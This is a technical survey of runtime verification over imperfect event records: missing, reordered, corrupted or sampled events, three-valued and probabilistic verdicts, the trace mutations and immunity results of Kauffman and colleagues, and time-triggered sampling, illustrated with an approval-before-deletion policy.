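# Runtime verification over lossy, sampled and partially observed execution traces

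## Monitors, traces and the ways a record can fall short

Runtime verification is a technique from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic and mathematics to establish whether programs and machines behave correctly. It checks a single run of a system against a written requirement, most often on the order and timing of events. Model checking, a better-known related technique, explores every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the system before the system runs. This gives stronger guarantees, but it needs a model, and a realistic model can have too many states to explore. Runtime verification can work without a model, but a clean result covers only the run that was checked.

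An *event* is one observable step of a system, such as a message sent or a file deleted. The *trace* is the full sequence of events that occurred in a run. A *monitor* is a program that reads events and returns a *verdict* on the requirement. It reads a *record*, the part of the trace that made it through the logging code, the network and the disk. Most of the literature assumes that the record and the trace are the same, as Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023) note in *Uncertainty in runtime verification*, their survey of the work that drops this assumption. When the two differ, the monitor may return a verdict on a run that did not occur.

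A simple example shows most of the difficulties. Suppose a company's approval policy lets a program delete files only after an approval, and one approval covers all later deletions. There are three kinds of event, *approve*, *delete* and *view*, where *view* stands for everything else. The trace "approve, delete, delete" complies with the policy, and "delete, approve" violates it.

### The policy as a formula

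Monitors need requirements in a precise language. The most common one is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about order to the usual "and", "or" and "not". A formula holds or fails at a given position of an infinite trace:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the next position.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later position.
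- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one.

A natural first attempt at the approval policy is ¬delete U approve. This is too strict. The until operator is "strong", meaning that its right-hand side has to come true at some point, so a system that never deletes anything and never asks for approval would break the rule. The correct formula allows for that system:

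(¬delete U approve) ∨ G ¬delete

Some authors prefer operators that look backwards, and write the same policy as "always, if a deletion occurs, an approval occurred earlier". Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so one can specify that an approval expires after 24 hours.

### Why a finite prefix needs three verdicts

LTL formulas describe infinite traces because servers and controllers have no natural last step, but a monitor only ever has a finite prefix of the trace. The standard way to handle this is a three-valued version of the logic, which Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018) restate in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*. The verdict on a prefix is true if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, false if every infinite continuation violates it, and "?" (inconclusive) otherwise.

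The approval policy uses all three values. After "view, view" the verdict is "?", since either an approval or a deletion could come next. A monitor for the policy therefore needs three states, one for each verdict. It starts in the "?" state, stays there on every view, and moves permanently to the true state if an approval comes first or to the false state if a deletion does. Such a monitor is a Moore machine, and standard constructions build one from any LTL formula.

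For other requirements, the verdict is always "?". Bartocci and colleagues use the rule that every request must eventually get a grant, and compare two records of seven cycles. The first has requests at cycles 1 and 4 and a single grant at cycle 3. The second has requests at cycles 1, 4 and 7 and grants at cycles 3 and 6, so only the last request, made just as the record ends, is still waiting. An engineer would suspect a bug in the first record but not in the second. The three-valued verdict is "?" for both, because a grant could still arrive or might never arrive. Bartocci and colleagues therefore measure how long past requests waited and use that to predict the outcome, which gives a more useful answer but no guarantee that it is correct.

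Every infinite trace either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, so "?" does not describe a third kind of trace. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) accordingly treats "?" as a placeholder for a truth value that the prefix does not yet determine.

Knowledge of the system can settle the verdict sooner. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) bases the verdict only on the continuations that a model of the system allows. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives a small example. A system emits p any number of times, then exactly one r or one e, then p forever, and the requirement is that the error e never occurs. A monitor without the model can never return true, because an e might always come next. With the model, it can return true at the first r, because only p can follow. An *assumption* is a statement about the system that is taken as true and rules out some traces.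 Nearly every method for defective records relies on at least one.

### How records come to be defective

The survey by Taleb and colleagues divides the causes into deliberate and accidental ones. Most of the entries below are theirs.

| Defect | Deliberate causes | Accidental causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events lost | Access control; deleted fields; load shedding | Broken link; missing or misfiled log statement |
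| Events reordered | Swapping entries to protect privacy | Network delay; a recorder that merges several updates |
| Events altered | Anonymisation; added noise | Storage corruption; sensor drift; ambiguous log messages |
| Events sampled | Skipping events to save computing time | |
| Times imprecise | Shifting dates by a random amount | Clocks that disagree |
| Record split among observers | Separate access rights | Distributed systems, where each machine logs its own events |

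Some of these shortfalls have ordinary causes. Logging software assigns each message a level such as DEBUG, WARN or ERROR, and an operator chooses which levels to keep. If a developer logs approvals at DEBUG and the operator keeps only WARN and above, the log contains the deletions but none of the approvals. Load shedding discards events when there are too many to record. Taleb and colleagues describe a media player whose logging library can produce only a fixed number of events per time interval and replaces the surplus with a marker that shows only that something happened. They also list impedance mismatch, where a log made for one purpose is poorly suited to another. For example, a log may hold only the sum of two values when the requirement concerns each of them.

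The most important factor for the monitor is whether the damage leaves a sign. The media player's marker is one such sign. Consecutive event numbers also provide one, because if events 6 and 8 arrive and 7 does not, event 7 occurred and is missing. A *gap* is a stretch of the trace that is absent from the record, with or without such a sign.

### Errors in both directions

A monitor that evaluates the record as if it were the trace can return the wrong verdict. If the run is "approve, delete" and the approval is missing, the record contains only "delete", the monitor returns false, and somebody investigates a violation that did not occur. If the run is "delete, approve" and the deletion is missing, the record contains only "approve" and the monitor returns true despite a real violation. The verdict is final once an approval is recorded, so no later event will correct it.

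Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, call an error of this second type a silent false all-clear. They consider it worse than an ordinary missed detection because whoever receives the verdict cannot tell it from a correct all-clear.

The fraction of events a monitor observes is a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. The approval policy depends only on whether an approval or a deletion comes first, so a monitor could lose every event after the first of these and still be right. Sampling, by contrast, can often produce a wrong verdict. In a compliant run of one approval followed by twenty deletions, a monitor that keeps each event independently with probability 0.1 raises a false alarm whenever it misses the approval and catches at least one deletion. This happens with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 79 percent.

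The record "delete" can come from the run "delete" or from the run "approve, delete" with the approval lost. The correct answers for these runs are opposite, so a monitor that must choose between true and false will be wrong about one of them, however it processes the record. Kekatos and colleagues prove a general form of this for incidents that can be detected only by combining events from several machines. If an adversary can suppress messages and delays have no upper limit, no monitor can be sound, always give a definite answer and meet a deadline all at once. Changing any one of several assumptions avoids this result. For example, a known limit on message delay makes a missing message informative, and a monitor without a deadline can wait.

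They study incidents that a finite set of events can establish and no further event can undo, such as five robots entering a zone at once. Once those events have arrived, the violation is certain whatever else is missing, and only a finding of compliance needs a complete record. Under the approval policy, however, a recorded deletion proves a violation only if no approval is missing from before it, and findings of violation and compliance both need a complete record, at least up to the first approval or deletion.

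### Verdicts over all possible traces

The way out is to stop treating the record as the trace and ask which traces could have produced it. A *possible trace* is any full trace that is consistent with the record, given what is known of how records get made. Write Poss(r) for the set of possible traces of a record r. The verdict on r is then:

- true, if every trace in Poss(r) satisfies the requirement;
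- false, if every trace in Poss(r) violates it;
- inconclusive, otherwise.

The three-valued verdict on a prefix is a special case where only the future is missing. If the run is still going, Poss(r) contains every way of filling the gaps combined with every continuation.

Several groups have arrived at this definition in different ways. In Bollig's version, an observer knows that a formula holds if it holds in all executions that look the same to that observer. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) treats each symbol in a record as a set of original sequences, so the record "2 n 2" represents two lost events, an n, and two more lost events. *Configuration Monitor Synthesis* (2024) constructs a monitor whose verdict on a lossy trace is the most specific one that covers the verdicts on all the traces that could have produced it. A formal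 trace mutation, a rule that relates each full trace to the damaged records it could leave, serves the same purpose for a wider range of damage.

Taleb and colleagues distinguish eight cases by how much information about the damage comes with the record. These cases give quite different results for the approval policy.

| Information in the record | Example | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One event is missing at a known place | (lost), delete | inconclusive |
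| An event occurred but is unreadable | approve, (unreadable), delete | true |
| Gap of unknown length at a known place | delete, (gap), approve | false |
| An event is one of a known set | (delete or view), delete | false |
| An event may or may not have occurred | (perhaps approve), delete | inconclusive |
| Two events occurred in unknown order | (approve and view, in either order), delete | true |
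| Events are missing or corrupted, with no sign | approve, delete | inconclusive |

The last row covers two of the eight cases. If any event could be missing anywhere, hardly any record supports a definite verdict on this policy. Taleb and colleagues say that none of the methods they survey handles this situation. Some records do support a definite verdict if we can assume that only certain events can be lost. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* includes such a model, called silent drop loss. If approvals pass through a reliable channel and only deletions can disappear, the record "delete" is a certain violation, because no approval can be missing, while the record "approve" is inconclusive, because a deletion may have preceded it. If only approvals can disappear, "approve" gives true and "delete" is inconclusive.

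A monitor is *sound* if its true and false verdicts are always right for the actual trace, and *complete* if it answers true or false whenever all possible traces have the same verdict. Soundness alone doesn't make a monitor useful, since one that always outputs "?" is sound. Taleb and colleagues use "complete" more strictly, for a monitor that returns a definite verdict at every event, so they call several methods incomplete even though those methods' "?" verdicts are unavoidable.

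The verdict over possible traces is sound provided that the actual trace belongs to Poss(r), because a requirement that holds for every trace in Poss(r) then holds for the actual trace too. If the assumptions are too broad, Poss(r) is larger than it needs to be and the monitor outputs "?" more often than necessary, but its definite verdicts are still correct. If the assumptions are so narrow that they exclude the actual trace, a definite verdict can be false, and nothing in the output will indicate the error.

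The other difficulty is computing time, because the number of possible traces grows quickly. Taleb and colleagues describe a method by Wang and colleagues for a recorder that stores the updates to a device's variables in frames and loses their order within each frame. If x changes once in a frame and y changes twice, that frame has three possible orders, and the number of possible traces multiplies with each frame. The method returns true or false only if all the possible orders give the same verdict. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 15.61 percent of traces ended inconclusively. They attribute this low share to most temporal operators being insensitive to order within a single frame. The routine that checks the possible orders took 97.7 percent of the running time.

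### Evaluating a formula part by part

A method that needs less computation gives each basic statement in the formula the value true, false or "?", and combines the values using the rules of strong Kleene logic. "True or ?" is true, because the unknown part cannot change the result. "False or ?" is "?", "false and ?" is false, and "not ?" is "?". The monitor applies these rules from the smallest parts of the formula upwards, without listing any traces.

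Bartocci and colleagues compare the two approaches for prefixes. Evaluating a formula part by part takes polynomial time, while finding the verdict over all continuations is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm for it can take exponential time in the worst case. They also prove that part-by-part evaluation is sound, meaning that whenever it gives true or false on a non-empty prefix, the verdict over all continuations is the same. It is not complete, and the standard example is "p or not p" where p is unknown. Each half is "?", so the whole is "?", although every possible trace satisfies the formula. This happens because the rules combine the two verdicts without taking into account that both halves depend on the same unknown.

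For the approval policy, the formula at each step amounts to "an approval occurs now, or no deletion occurs now and the policy holds from the next step on". Evaluating this step by step gives exactly the verdict over possible traces if what is unknown at one step has no bearing on what is unknown at another. If the unknowns are linked, the evaluation can lose precision. In the sixth row of the table, for example, an approval and a view occur in unknown order, followed by a deletion. Whether the event is an approval is unknown at each of the first two positions, so step-by-step evaluation gives "?". The correct verdict is true, because the approval must be in one of those positions and the deletion comes after both. Reordered records contain many such links.

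One can also build the semantics part by part without giving each part a single truth value. In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) attach to each part of a formula the sets of prefixes that settle it, and so recover the exact three-valued verdict. They also formalise formula progression, in which the monitor rewrites the formula after each event into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For the approval policy, a view leaves the formula unchanged, an approval reduces it to true, and a deletion reduces it to false.

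The prefix semantics assumes that the monitor has seen every event up to the present, so it was not designed for missing past events. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, therefore apply the Kleene rules to records with explicit gaps. The monitor's record begins as one gap from time zero to infinity, and each message removes part of it. If the first message to arrive reports a deletion at time 3.0, the stretch before 3.0 is still a gap and the approval policy is undecided. A late message reporting an approval at 2.0 would establish compliance once the monitor can rule out any deletion before 2.0. Confirmation that nothing happened before 3.0 would establish a violation. Basin and colleagues prove that closing a gap can turn an unknown verdict into true or false but can never reverse a true or false verdict.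 Without that property, a monitor that receives messages late would have to withdraw verdicts.

### Graded answers

An inconclusive verdict is the same whether a violation is unlikely or as likely as not. If the likelihood of each possible trace can be estimated, the monitor can instead return the probability that the requirement holds. In *Monitoring with uncertainty*, Bartocci and Grosu (2013) learn a statistical model from complete runs, in their early work a hidden Markov model, and use it to fill the gaps. Their example is the rule that every a must have a later c, checked on the record a b b c – b c, where the dash is a gap. If the run has ended, this record needs no probabilities, because the last c comes after anything the gap may have held. Probabilities are needed for a record such as a b b c –, which ends in the gap.

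Suppose the approval policy is checked against the record "(lost), delete", and assume for illustration that each event is independently an approval with probability 0.7, a deletion with probability 0.1 or a view with probability 0.2. The run complied only if the lost event was an approval, so the probability of compliance is 0.7. With two lost events before the deletion, the run complied if the first was an approval, or if the first was a view and the second an approval, so the probability is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. Taleb and colleagues mention a cruder measure that needs no model, the fraction of possible traces that lead to each verdict. With one lost event, the fraction that comply is one third. This is equivalent to assuming that all three kinds of event are equally likely, which would be badly off in a company where nearly every session opens with an approval.

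## Spacecraft telemetry that arrives late, altered or not at all

Data from the Mars Science Laboratory rover, Curiosity, reach Earth out of order, and some low-priority messages arrive days after the rover sent them. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, use the rover to motivate a theory they first published in 2019. They also mention a debugging channel on ARM processors that can lose data when many events occur at once. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention drones, where dropped telemetry causes spurious readings and engineers have had to tune the monitors by hand.

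The previous section defined the verdict on a record by considering every trace that could have produced it. Kauffman and colleagues instead keep the ordinary monitor, which treats the record as the trace, and ask for which requirements its verdicts are still correct. They assume that engineers know only what kinds of damage the channel can do, and that the monitor gets no sign of where the damage is. The answer depends on the requirement and the channel, not on the particular run, so engineers can work it out before launch. Kauffman and colleagues proved their results for abstract traces and did not test them on rover telemetry.

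### Four mutations

A *trace mutation* is a set of pairs (σ, σ′) of finite traces, where σ is what happened and σ′ is what the monitor could receive. Kauffman and colleagues define four. Below, α and β stand for finite, possibly empty sequences of events, and x and y for single events.

- Loss removes an event, so αxβ becomes αβ. For example, "approve, view, delete" becomes "approve, delete".
- Corruption replaces an event with any other, so αxβ becomes αyβ. For example, "approve, delete" becomes "view, delete".
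- Stutter repeats an event, so αxβ becomes αxxβ. For example, "approve, delete" becomes "approve, delete, delete".
- Out-of-order swaps two neighbouring events, so αxyβ becomes αyxβ. For example, "approve, delete" becomes "delete, approve".

The loss and stutter mutations also pair every trace with itself, because a channel that can lose or repeat events may still deliver a trace unchanged. A union of mutations describes a channel with several faults.

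Each mutation damages a trace in one place, so Kauffman and colleagues represent repeated damage with Mᵏ, the mutation M applied up to k times. M¹ is M, and Mᵏ⁺¹ contains every pair in Mᵏ and every pair (σ₁, σ₃) for which there is a σ₂ with (σ₁, σ₂) in Mᵏ and (σ₂, σ₃) in M. For example, if a message arrives after fifty that were sent later, it has gone through fifty swaps.

Loss, corruption and stutter together can turn any non-empty trace into any other. For example, stutter can repeat "approve", and corruption can then change the two copies to "delete" and "view". In general, stutter or loss brings the trace to the right length, and corruption then changes the events one by one. The traces have to be non-empty because stutter can only copy an existing event. This theorem also explains why the list has no mutation for inserting a spurious event, since a stutter followed by a corruption has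 the same effect.

The theorem does not need the out-of-order mutation, because two corruptions can have the same effect as a swap. Kauffman and colleagues keep it because it is more precise, since a channel that only reorders events does far less harm than one that can change any event into any other. They encourage engineers to define mutations that fit their own channel, such as a channel that can lose low-priority messages but always delivers high-priority ones.

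### Immunity, and why one mutation is enough

Here v(σ) is the monitor's verdict on the finite trace σ. A requirement is *immune* to a mutation if v(σ) = v(σ′) for every pair (σ, σ′) in the mutation.

Whether this holds depends on which verdicts the monitor can return. Some monitors have four, because they split "?" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", according to whether the prefix would satisfy the requirement if the run stopped there. Under the rule that every request must eventually get a grant, "request, grant" is then presumably true and "grant, request" is presumably false, so the rule is not immune to reordering. With only the verdicts true, false and "?", both prefixes get "?" and the swap doesn't change the verdict. Kauffman and colleagues call immunity with these three verdicts *true-false immunity*.

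A requirement is immune to Mᵏ, for any k, exactly when it is immune to M¹. Immunity to Mᵏ implies immunity to M¹ because Mᵏ contains M¹. The converse follows by induction on k. Suppose the requirement is immune to M¹ and Mᵏ, and take any pair (σ₁, σ₃) in Mᵏ⁺¹. If the pair is already in Mᵏ, the two verdicts are equal by hypothesis. Otherwise there is a σ₂ with (σ₁, σ₂) in Mᵏ and (σ₂, σ₃) in M¹, so v(σ₁) = v(σ₂) = v(σ₃).

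By the theorem, checking the loss of one event is enough to learn whether a requirement is immune to any amount of loss. A requirement is not immune if one lost event can ever change its verdict, whether the channel loses one event a year or half of all events.

The proof assumes that any sequence of events could be a real trace, because immunity to M¹ has to apply to σ₂ as well. Without that assumption, the result can fail. Suppose every finished run of some system is "approve, approve, delete". If one event is lost, the record is "approve, delete" or "approve, approve", and the verdict on the approval policy is still true. If both approvals are lost, the record is "delete" and the verdict is false. Sending the approval twice therefore protects against one loss but not two, which a theory that treats all traces as possible cannot express. Kauffman and colleagues suggest adding partial models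 of the system as future work. This report returns to methods that use such assumptions to narrow the possible traces when it discusses partly hidden machines.

### Monitorability over an unreliable channel

Immunity alone does not make a requirement worth monitoring. For example, "a occurs infinitely often" is true-false immune to every mutation because its verdict is "?" on every finite prefix, whatever the trace contains. Kauffman and colleagues therefore call a requirement *monitorable over an unreliable channel* if it is monitorable over a perfect channel and true-false immune to the channel's mutation.

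The literature has several definitions of monitorability over a perfect channel, and their definition works with any of them. The classical definition requires every finite prefix to have some continuation that leads to a verdict of true or false. The approval policy meets this requirement because, after any number of views, an approval or a deletion would determine the verdict.

The first worked example is the requirement "eventually a", which becomes true at the first a and is "?" until then. Reordering a finite trace neither adds nor removes an a, so the out-of-order mutation does not change the verdict, and the requirement is monitorable over a channel that only reorders events. If a trace contains a single a and the channel loses it, the verdict changes from true to "?", so the requirement is not monitorable over a lossy channel. A true verdict on a lossy record is still always right,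 because loss cannot create an a.

The rover's delayed messages fit the reordering model only after they arrive, because the out-of-order mutation compares two traces with the same events. Kauffman and colleagues deliberately ignore when the monitor reaches its verdict. But if somebody has to act on the verdict before the backlog comes in, the late messages are missing from the record, just as lost ones would be.

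The approval policy is immune to stutter because its verdict depends only on whether an approval or a deletion comes first, and repeating an event does not change that. The immunity also follows from the formula, (¬delete U approve) ∨ G ¬delete, since any formula without the "next" operator is immune to stutter. It depends on one approval covering all later deletions. If each deletion needed its own approval, a compliant run "approve, delete" would look like a violation when the deletion message was duplicated.

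Losing events can make either verdict wrong, as the previous section showed with a missing approval and a missing deletion. Reordering them can too, because a swap can turn "approve, delete" into "delete, approve" or the reverse.

### Trustworthy verdicts

Because a requirement can fail the immunity test and still have a reliable verdict, Kauffman and colleagues also judge verdicts one at a time. A verdict is *trustworthy* for a requirement and a mutation if, for every pair (σ, σ′), whenever the monitor returns it on the record σ′, it would also return it on the trace σ. When the monitor returns a trustworthy verdict, every possible trace of the record (in the previous section's sense) has that verdict, so the ordinary monitor can be trusted without working out the possible traces. A requirement is immune exactly when all its verdicts are trustworthy. As with immunity, checking a single application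 of the mutation is enough to establish trustworthiness.

The table compares the approval policy with two simpler requirements.

| Mutation | An approval occurs eventually | No deletion ever occurs | Approval policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | true | false | none |
| Corruption | none | none | none |
| Stutter | all | all | all |
| Out-of-order | all | all | "?" only |

If events may be missing from the record, a recorded deletion still proves that somebody deleted something, but the absence of deletions doesn't prove that nobody did. If events may be out of order, the only verdict on the approval policy that remains reliable is "?", which the monitor returns when the record contains only views. That verdict is correct because the record would contain only views in any order, but it is of little use.

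Kauffman and colleagues find such results without working through each requirement by extending a classification from Peled and Havelund. It groups requirements by whether a finite prefix can always, sometimes or never prove a violation, and likewise for satisfaction. For the approval policy, a finite prefix can always prove a violation, because every violating trace contains a first deletion with no approval before it. It can only sometimes prove satisfaction, because an endless run of views complies, but no event in it proves this.

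These categories are too coarse for damaged records, so Kauffman and colleagues add narrower classes:

- A requirement is *tolerant* if inserting events into a satisfying trace never makes it violate the requirement. Its true verdict is trustworthy under loss.
- A requirement is *permissive* if inserting events into a violating trace never makes it satisfy the requirement. Its false verdict is trustworthy under loss.
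- A requirement is *proximate* if repeating an event can change whether a trace satisfies it. "The next event is an approval" is an example. All requirements outside this class are immune to stutter.
- *Inclusion* and *exclusion* requirements depend only on whether certain events occur at all, as "an approval occurs eventually" and "no deletion ever occurs" do. Both kinds are immune to reordering.

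The two results on loss hold because the original trace is the record with some events put back. If putting events back can never turn satisfaction into violation, a true verdict on the record also holds for the original. The approval policy is neither tolerant nor permissive, because inserting a deletion at the start of a satisfying trace makes it violate the policy, and inserting an approval at the start of a violating trace makes it comply.

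Kauffman and colleagues also state the converse for loss, that a true verdict is trustworthy only for tolerant requirements, but this is too strong. One counterexample is the requirement that an approval occurs at some point or every event is a view. It is not tolerant, because an endless run of views satisfies it and the same run with one deletion event added does not. A true verdict is still trustworthy, because a monitor returns true only after it has received an approval, and loss cannot create one. Membership in the classes is therefore enough to show that a verdict can be trusted, but showing that it cannot requires a pair of traces on which the verdict goes wrong, as in the examples for the approval policy.

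To find out how common the favourable cases are, Kauffman and colleagues used a 1999 survey in which Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett sorted existing specifications into patterns. Of these specifications, 78.9 percent apply to a whole run, and 37.2 percent of those require that something hold always, never, at least once or a bounded number of times. Kauffman and colleagues class this last group as immune to stutter and reordering, and a verdict on them can be trusted even when events are lost. Precedence patterns, which include the approval policy, are immune to stutter. Response patterns, such as "every request eventually gets a grant", never receive a definite verdict over any channel.

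The article reports precedence patterns at 56.8 percent and response patterns at 5.9 percent. These figures appear to be swapped, since response was the most common pattern in the 1999 survey. If so, a monitor cannot reach a definite verdict on more than half of the whole-run specifications even from a perfect record, and the case for monitoring over unreliable channels depends mainly on the 37.2 percent.

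### Deciding immunity with automata

The classes cover only the four standard mutations. For mutations that engineers define themselves, Kauffman and colleagues give an automata-based algorithm that handles any requirement a Büchi automaton can express, including everything in LTL. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts those on which it can visit an accepting state infinitely often.

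The construction begins with two such automata, one for the requirement and one for its negation. A standard procedure converts each into a deterministic automaton that reads finite prefixes and rejects a prefix once the original automaton could accept no continuation of it. The verdict is false if the automaton for the requirement rejects, true if the automaton for the negation rejects, and "?" if neither does. The requirement is true-false immune exactly when neither automaton can accept one member of a pair in the mutation and reject the other.

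The algorithm checks each automaton as follows:

1. From every reachable state, it runs the automaton on a short original trace and on its mutated version. The two runs may end in different states, and the algorithm records that these must be equivalent.
2. For each pair of states recorded as equivalent, it follows every possible next event from both, and records the resulting states as equivalent too. It repeats this until nothing new appears.
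3. If some group of equivalent states contains both an accepting and a rejecting state, the requirement is not immune. Otherwise it is.

For the approval policy, both automata have the monitor's three states, "undecided", "approved" and "violated", and differ only in which state rejects. To test loss, the algorithm compares reading one event with reading nothing. From "undecided", reading an approval leads to "approved" and reading nothing leaves the state unchanged, so these two states must be equivalent. A deletion leads from "undecided" to "violated", which adds "violated" to the group. The group now contains all three states, including a rejecting one, so the policy is not immune to loss. To test stutter, the algorithm compares reading an event once with reading it twice. Both always lead to the same state, so no states are grouped and the policy is immune to stutter.

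A custom mutation can give a better result for lossy channels. Suppose the protocol guarantees delivery of approvals and deletions, and only views can be lost. A view never changes the monitor's state, so the policy is immune to this loss, and the ordinary monitor is right however many views go missing. For this policy, giving approvals and deletions the right priority would solve the problem.

The running time is proportional to n × mˡ × f(M), where n is the number of states, m the number of different events, l the length of the shortest trace on which the mutation can act, and f(M) the number of ways it can damage such a trace. The length l is 1 for loss, corruption and stutter and 2 for out-of-order, so the time for these mutations grows about linearly with the size of the automaton. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable, but a custom mutation that needs long traces takes a long time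 to process because l is an exponent.

Building the deterministic automata takes much more computation, and starting from a Büchi automaton it can need doubly exponential space in the worst case. Kauffman and colleagues consider this acceptable because it happens once, before the system runs, and a monitor has to be built in any case. Their algorithm decides only immunity. They leave to future work a procedure for deciding whether a single verdict is trustworthy under a custom mutation.

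The theory also covers only the order of events. Its traces have no timestamps, so it does not apply to a rule that an approval expires after 24 hours. Kauffman's research group has since studied which timed requirements can be monitored at all, according to CritLab's summary of the group's work, *understanding and pushing the limits of monitoring in a real-time setting*. Whether a requirement can be monitored is decidable for one class of deterministic timed automata and undecidable for nondeterministic ones.

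### When the record shows where events are missing

The results so far assume that a lossy record looks like a complete one. Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister's *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces* (2017) instead assumes that losses are marked and *transient*, meaning that events eventually get through again. Its algorithm determines whether a monitor can check a given LTL formula soundly despite such losses and, if so, constructs one.

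A monitor can recover from a marked loss when checking some requirements, such as the rule that every a must be followed by a b. *RitHM* (Joshi, 2015), an earlier thesis on the same approach, constructs a loss-tolerant monitor for this rule. After a gap, it is unknown whether an earlier a still needs a b. If the next event is a b, no earlier a still needs one, whatever the gap contained, and the monitor can return to "presumably true". If the next event is an a, that a needs a b, and the monitor can return to "presumably false". Either event makes the monitor's state known exactly again, without recovering the lost events.

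With the approval policy, the monitor does not recover in this way. If a gap precedes the first recorded approval or deletion, an approval or a deletion may have been lost in it, and the monitor cannot tell from later events which came first. It must return "?" from then on unless somebody recovers the missing events. Marking gaps still helps, because the verdict is certain when no gap is marked before the first approval or deletion.

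Joshi and colleagues also introduce *monotonicity*, meaning that the loss-tolerant monitor's verdict still holds if the lost events are later recovered. This resembles Basin and colleagues' result that closing a gap never reverses a definite verdict. Joshi and colleagues tested the method on common LTL patterns and on traces from Google's computing clusters and the media player MPlayer, and report that it was practical and efficient. A mark can also carry a summary, such as the number of events lost, as in the monitors of *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*.

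### A logic for stating these results

Monitorability, immunity and trustworthiness each have several competing definitions, and it is often unclear whether two of them agree. Ferguson and colleagues' logic EDMon is meant to provide one language in which to state and compare them. It adds three kinds of operator to LTL:

- D φ, read "determines φ", comes from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. It expresses that the events received so far settle φ, whatever happens next. This corresponds to the verdict true, and D ¬φ corresponds to false.
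- ⟨μ⟩ A expresses that A holds after some way of applying the mutation μ, and [μ] A that it holds after every way. The basic mutations are the four defined above, and one can combine, repeat or reverse them.
- ⟨obs⟩ A concerns what holds after observing a further event.

A formula is true or false at a pair consisting of a finite prefix of the run and its infinite remainder. Mutations change only the prefix, which models a channel that damages events already sent but does not affect future ones.

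Reversing a mutation is useful because it leads from a record back to the traces that could have produced it. If loss⁻ is the reverse of loss, we can express that the true verdict on φ is trustworthy under loss by requiring that this formula hold everywhere:

D φ → [loss⁻] D φ

In words, if the record establishes that φ is true, then so does every trace that could have left this record by losing at most one event. The formula fails for the approval policy on the record "approve", because that record establishes that the policy holds but could have come from "delete, approve", which establishes that the policy is violated. Repeating the reversed mutation any number of times gives [(loss⁻)*] D φ, which is the previous section's true verdict over all possible traces for a channel that can lose any events. EDMon can therefore express both the ordinary monitor's verdict and the verdict over possible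 traces, and trustworthiness is the claim that the first implies the second.

Ferguson and colleagues show that EDMon can formalise three of the dominant definitions of monitorability and can express and prove central results about immunity. They restrict the syntax so that temporal operators apply only to plain LTL formulas. The syntax therefore allows D X p (the prefix determines that p holds next) but not X D p (the next prefix will determine p). They do not attempt a complete set of axioms or a complexity analysis, so an engineer who wants to know whether a particular requirement is immune still needs the automaton algorithm.

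## A program watched only part of the time to limit overhead

When a monitor shares a processor with the program it checks, engineers often drop events on purpose because checking all of them takes too long. They choose these gaps, unlike the ones left by a rover's lost messages, so they know where the gaps are and can decide what to record about them.

To report events to a monitor, engineers *instrument* the program by adding code wherever a relevant event can occur. In *event-triggered* monitoring, this code pauses the program at each event while the monitor runs. The overhead depends mostly on how often events occur. In *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, Huang, Seyster and colleagues recorded every assignment to an integer variable in two programs. The compression program bzip2, which assigns to one of its variables 2.5 billion times in a run, took about 120 percent longer.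 The search tool grep took only about 9 percent longer, because it spends most of its time waiting for the disk.

Bodden, Hendren and colleagues report a similar spread in *Collaborative runtime verification with tracematches*. Their earlier optimisations usually brought the overhead below 10 percent, but it stayed above 100 percent for some requirements and programs. Guan and Legunsen (2024) studied the unit tests of 1,571 open-source projects in *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*. They found that instrumenting the code before the run rather than during it greatly reduces the overhead for many projects.

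Monitoring also changes a program's timing. Events tend to come in bursts, and monitoring each burst delays the program by an amount that is hard to predict. In a real-time system, which has to respond by fixed deadlines, these delays can cause failures.

### Polling at fixed intervals

In *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister run the monitor on a timer to make the delays predictable. In *time-triggered* monitoring, a sampler wakes at fixed intervals, reads the variables that the requirement mentions and passes their values to an ordinary monitor. Sampling can lose information when one variable changes twice between two samples, or when two variables both change. For example, a program might set one flag at the first approval and another at the first deletion. If both flags change between two samples, the second sample shows that both are set but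 not whether the approval or the deletion came first.

The sampling period must therefore be no longer than the shortest possible time between two relevant changes. Bonakdarpour and colleagues compute this time from the program's control-flow graph, a diagram of which blocks of instructions can run after which:

1. They put each instruction that changes a monitored variable into a block of its own, called a critical block.
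2. They label every arrow in the graph with the shortest time in which the block it leaves can finish.
3. They remove the other blocks, except the starting block and any final one, and add up the times along the paths through them. Where several paths join the same two blocks, they keep the shortest.
4. The smallest label on any arrow leaving a critical block is the longest safe sampling period.

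In the example, a program assigns b and then immediately c, and each instruction takes one time unit, so the period is one unit. The method uses best-case times because slower execution only lengthens the time between changes.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove that with this period the three-valued verdict on the samples equals the verdict on the full run, for every LTL formula without the "next" operator. Their proof works through the formula part by part, which three-valued verdicts do not strictly allow, but the result also follows from a simpler property of these formulas: repeating a state (stutter) does not change their verdicts. The samples contain every change in the right order and differ from the full run only in how many times each combination of values repeats. Polling therefore gives the right verdict on the approval policy. It cannot check a rule such as "if p holds, q holds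 in the very next state", because the program may pass through several states between samples.

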